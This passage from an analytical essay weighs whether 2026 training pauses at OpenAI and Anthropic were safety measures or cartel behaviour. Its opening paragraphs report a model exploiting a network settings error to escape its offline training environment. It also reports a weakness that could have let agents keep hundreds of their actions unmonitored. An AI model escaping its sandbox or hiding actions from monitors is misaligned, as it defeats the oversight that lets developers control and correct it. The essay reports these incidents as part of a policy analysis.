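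The September pause came eight days after the alleged agreement, which makes its timing more suspicious, but it had a specific cause. On 20 September a model exploited an error in OpenAI's network settings to get out of the "offline world" of saved web pages in which it was supposed to train, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI stopped frontier training, had teams of its own agents attack the defences, and fixed weaknesses they found. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. GPT-6 Sol and Luna went on sale two days into the pause, and no one has identified a planned release that customers lost because of it.

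A cartel would gain little from a pause that began with one member's security failure and ended as soon as that member had fixed it. However, one of OpenAI's restrictions has no clear end. The company will train frontier models without live internet access until better safeguards justify a change, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI did not describe the improvements it is waiting for. Because this restriction applies only to OpenAI, it is more a problem of accountability than of competition.

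OpenAI also decided for itself that it was safe to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Sceptics therefore have as much reason to doubt that the pause was long enough as to suspect that it was a favour to competitors.

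There is no public sign that OpenAI's competitors checked the pause either. In the game, a promise that nobody checks is worth little, so this is evidence against a serious agreement of either kind. But labs can monitor release dates and list prices without inspectors, because both are public. Any lab would notice if a competitor broke a promise to release fewer models, though it would not notice a secret training run. An agreement that limited releases but didn't let labs inspect each other's training would therefore suit a cartel better than it would suit labs worried about what their models might do before release.

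### Anthropic's policy on pausing alone

On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that for several weeks it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Like OpenAI's August pause, this came before the essay and covered the risky part of training, so it is hard to explain as the result of a deal struck on 12 September.

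Anthropic's written policy is less helpful to its defence. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, and used to commit it to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Axios reported that Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, citing what could happen if one developer paused alone. In June it made a related argument, quoted by Felstead, that a slowdown which "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically" could leave everyone less safe.

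In terms of the game, Anthropic had promised to accept a payoff of 1 if it had to, and now it would slow only if others did. A company that cared about safety could sincerely take that position, since its own pause might do little good while less careful labs carried on. A would-be cartel member would take it too, because cutting output alone only gives customers to competitors. Critics can add that the change was commercially convenient, as it left Anthropic free to keep developing the models it sells. Seven months before its chief executive asked competitors to slow down together, Anthropic gave up the promise that would have best distinguished it from a cartel member, though the revision doesn't show that it wanted a cartel.

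Anthropic's conditions for a joint pause, published in June, are consistent with either a safety agreement or a cartel. It wanted several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Those conditions would prevent a reckless developer from taking the lead, but also a competitor from taking the paused labs' customers.

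Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model may be better evidence than any of these statements. If OpenAI and Google keep to their own schedules, Anthropic will have accepted the disadvantage of slowing down alone, which its policy no longer requires. If one of them announces a similar delay without an accident or failed safety test to explain it, the subscribers will have a much stronger reason to ask what the companies told each other.
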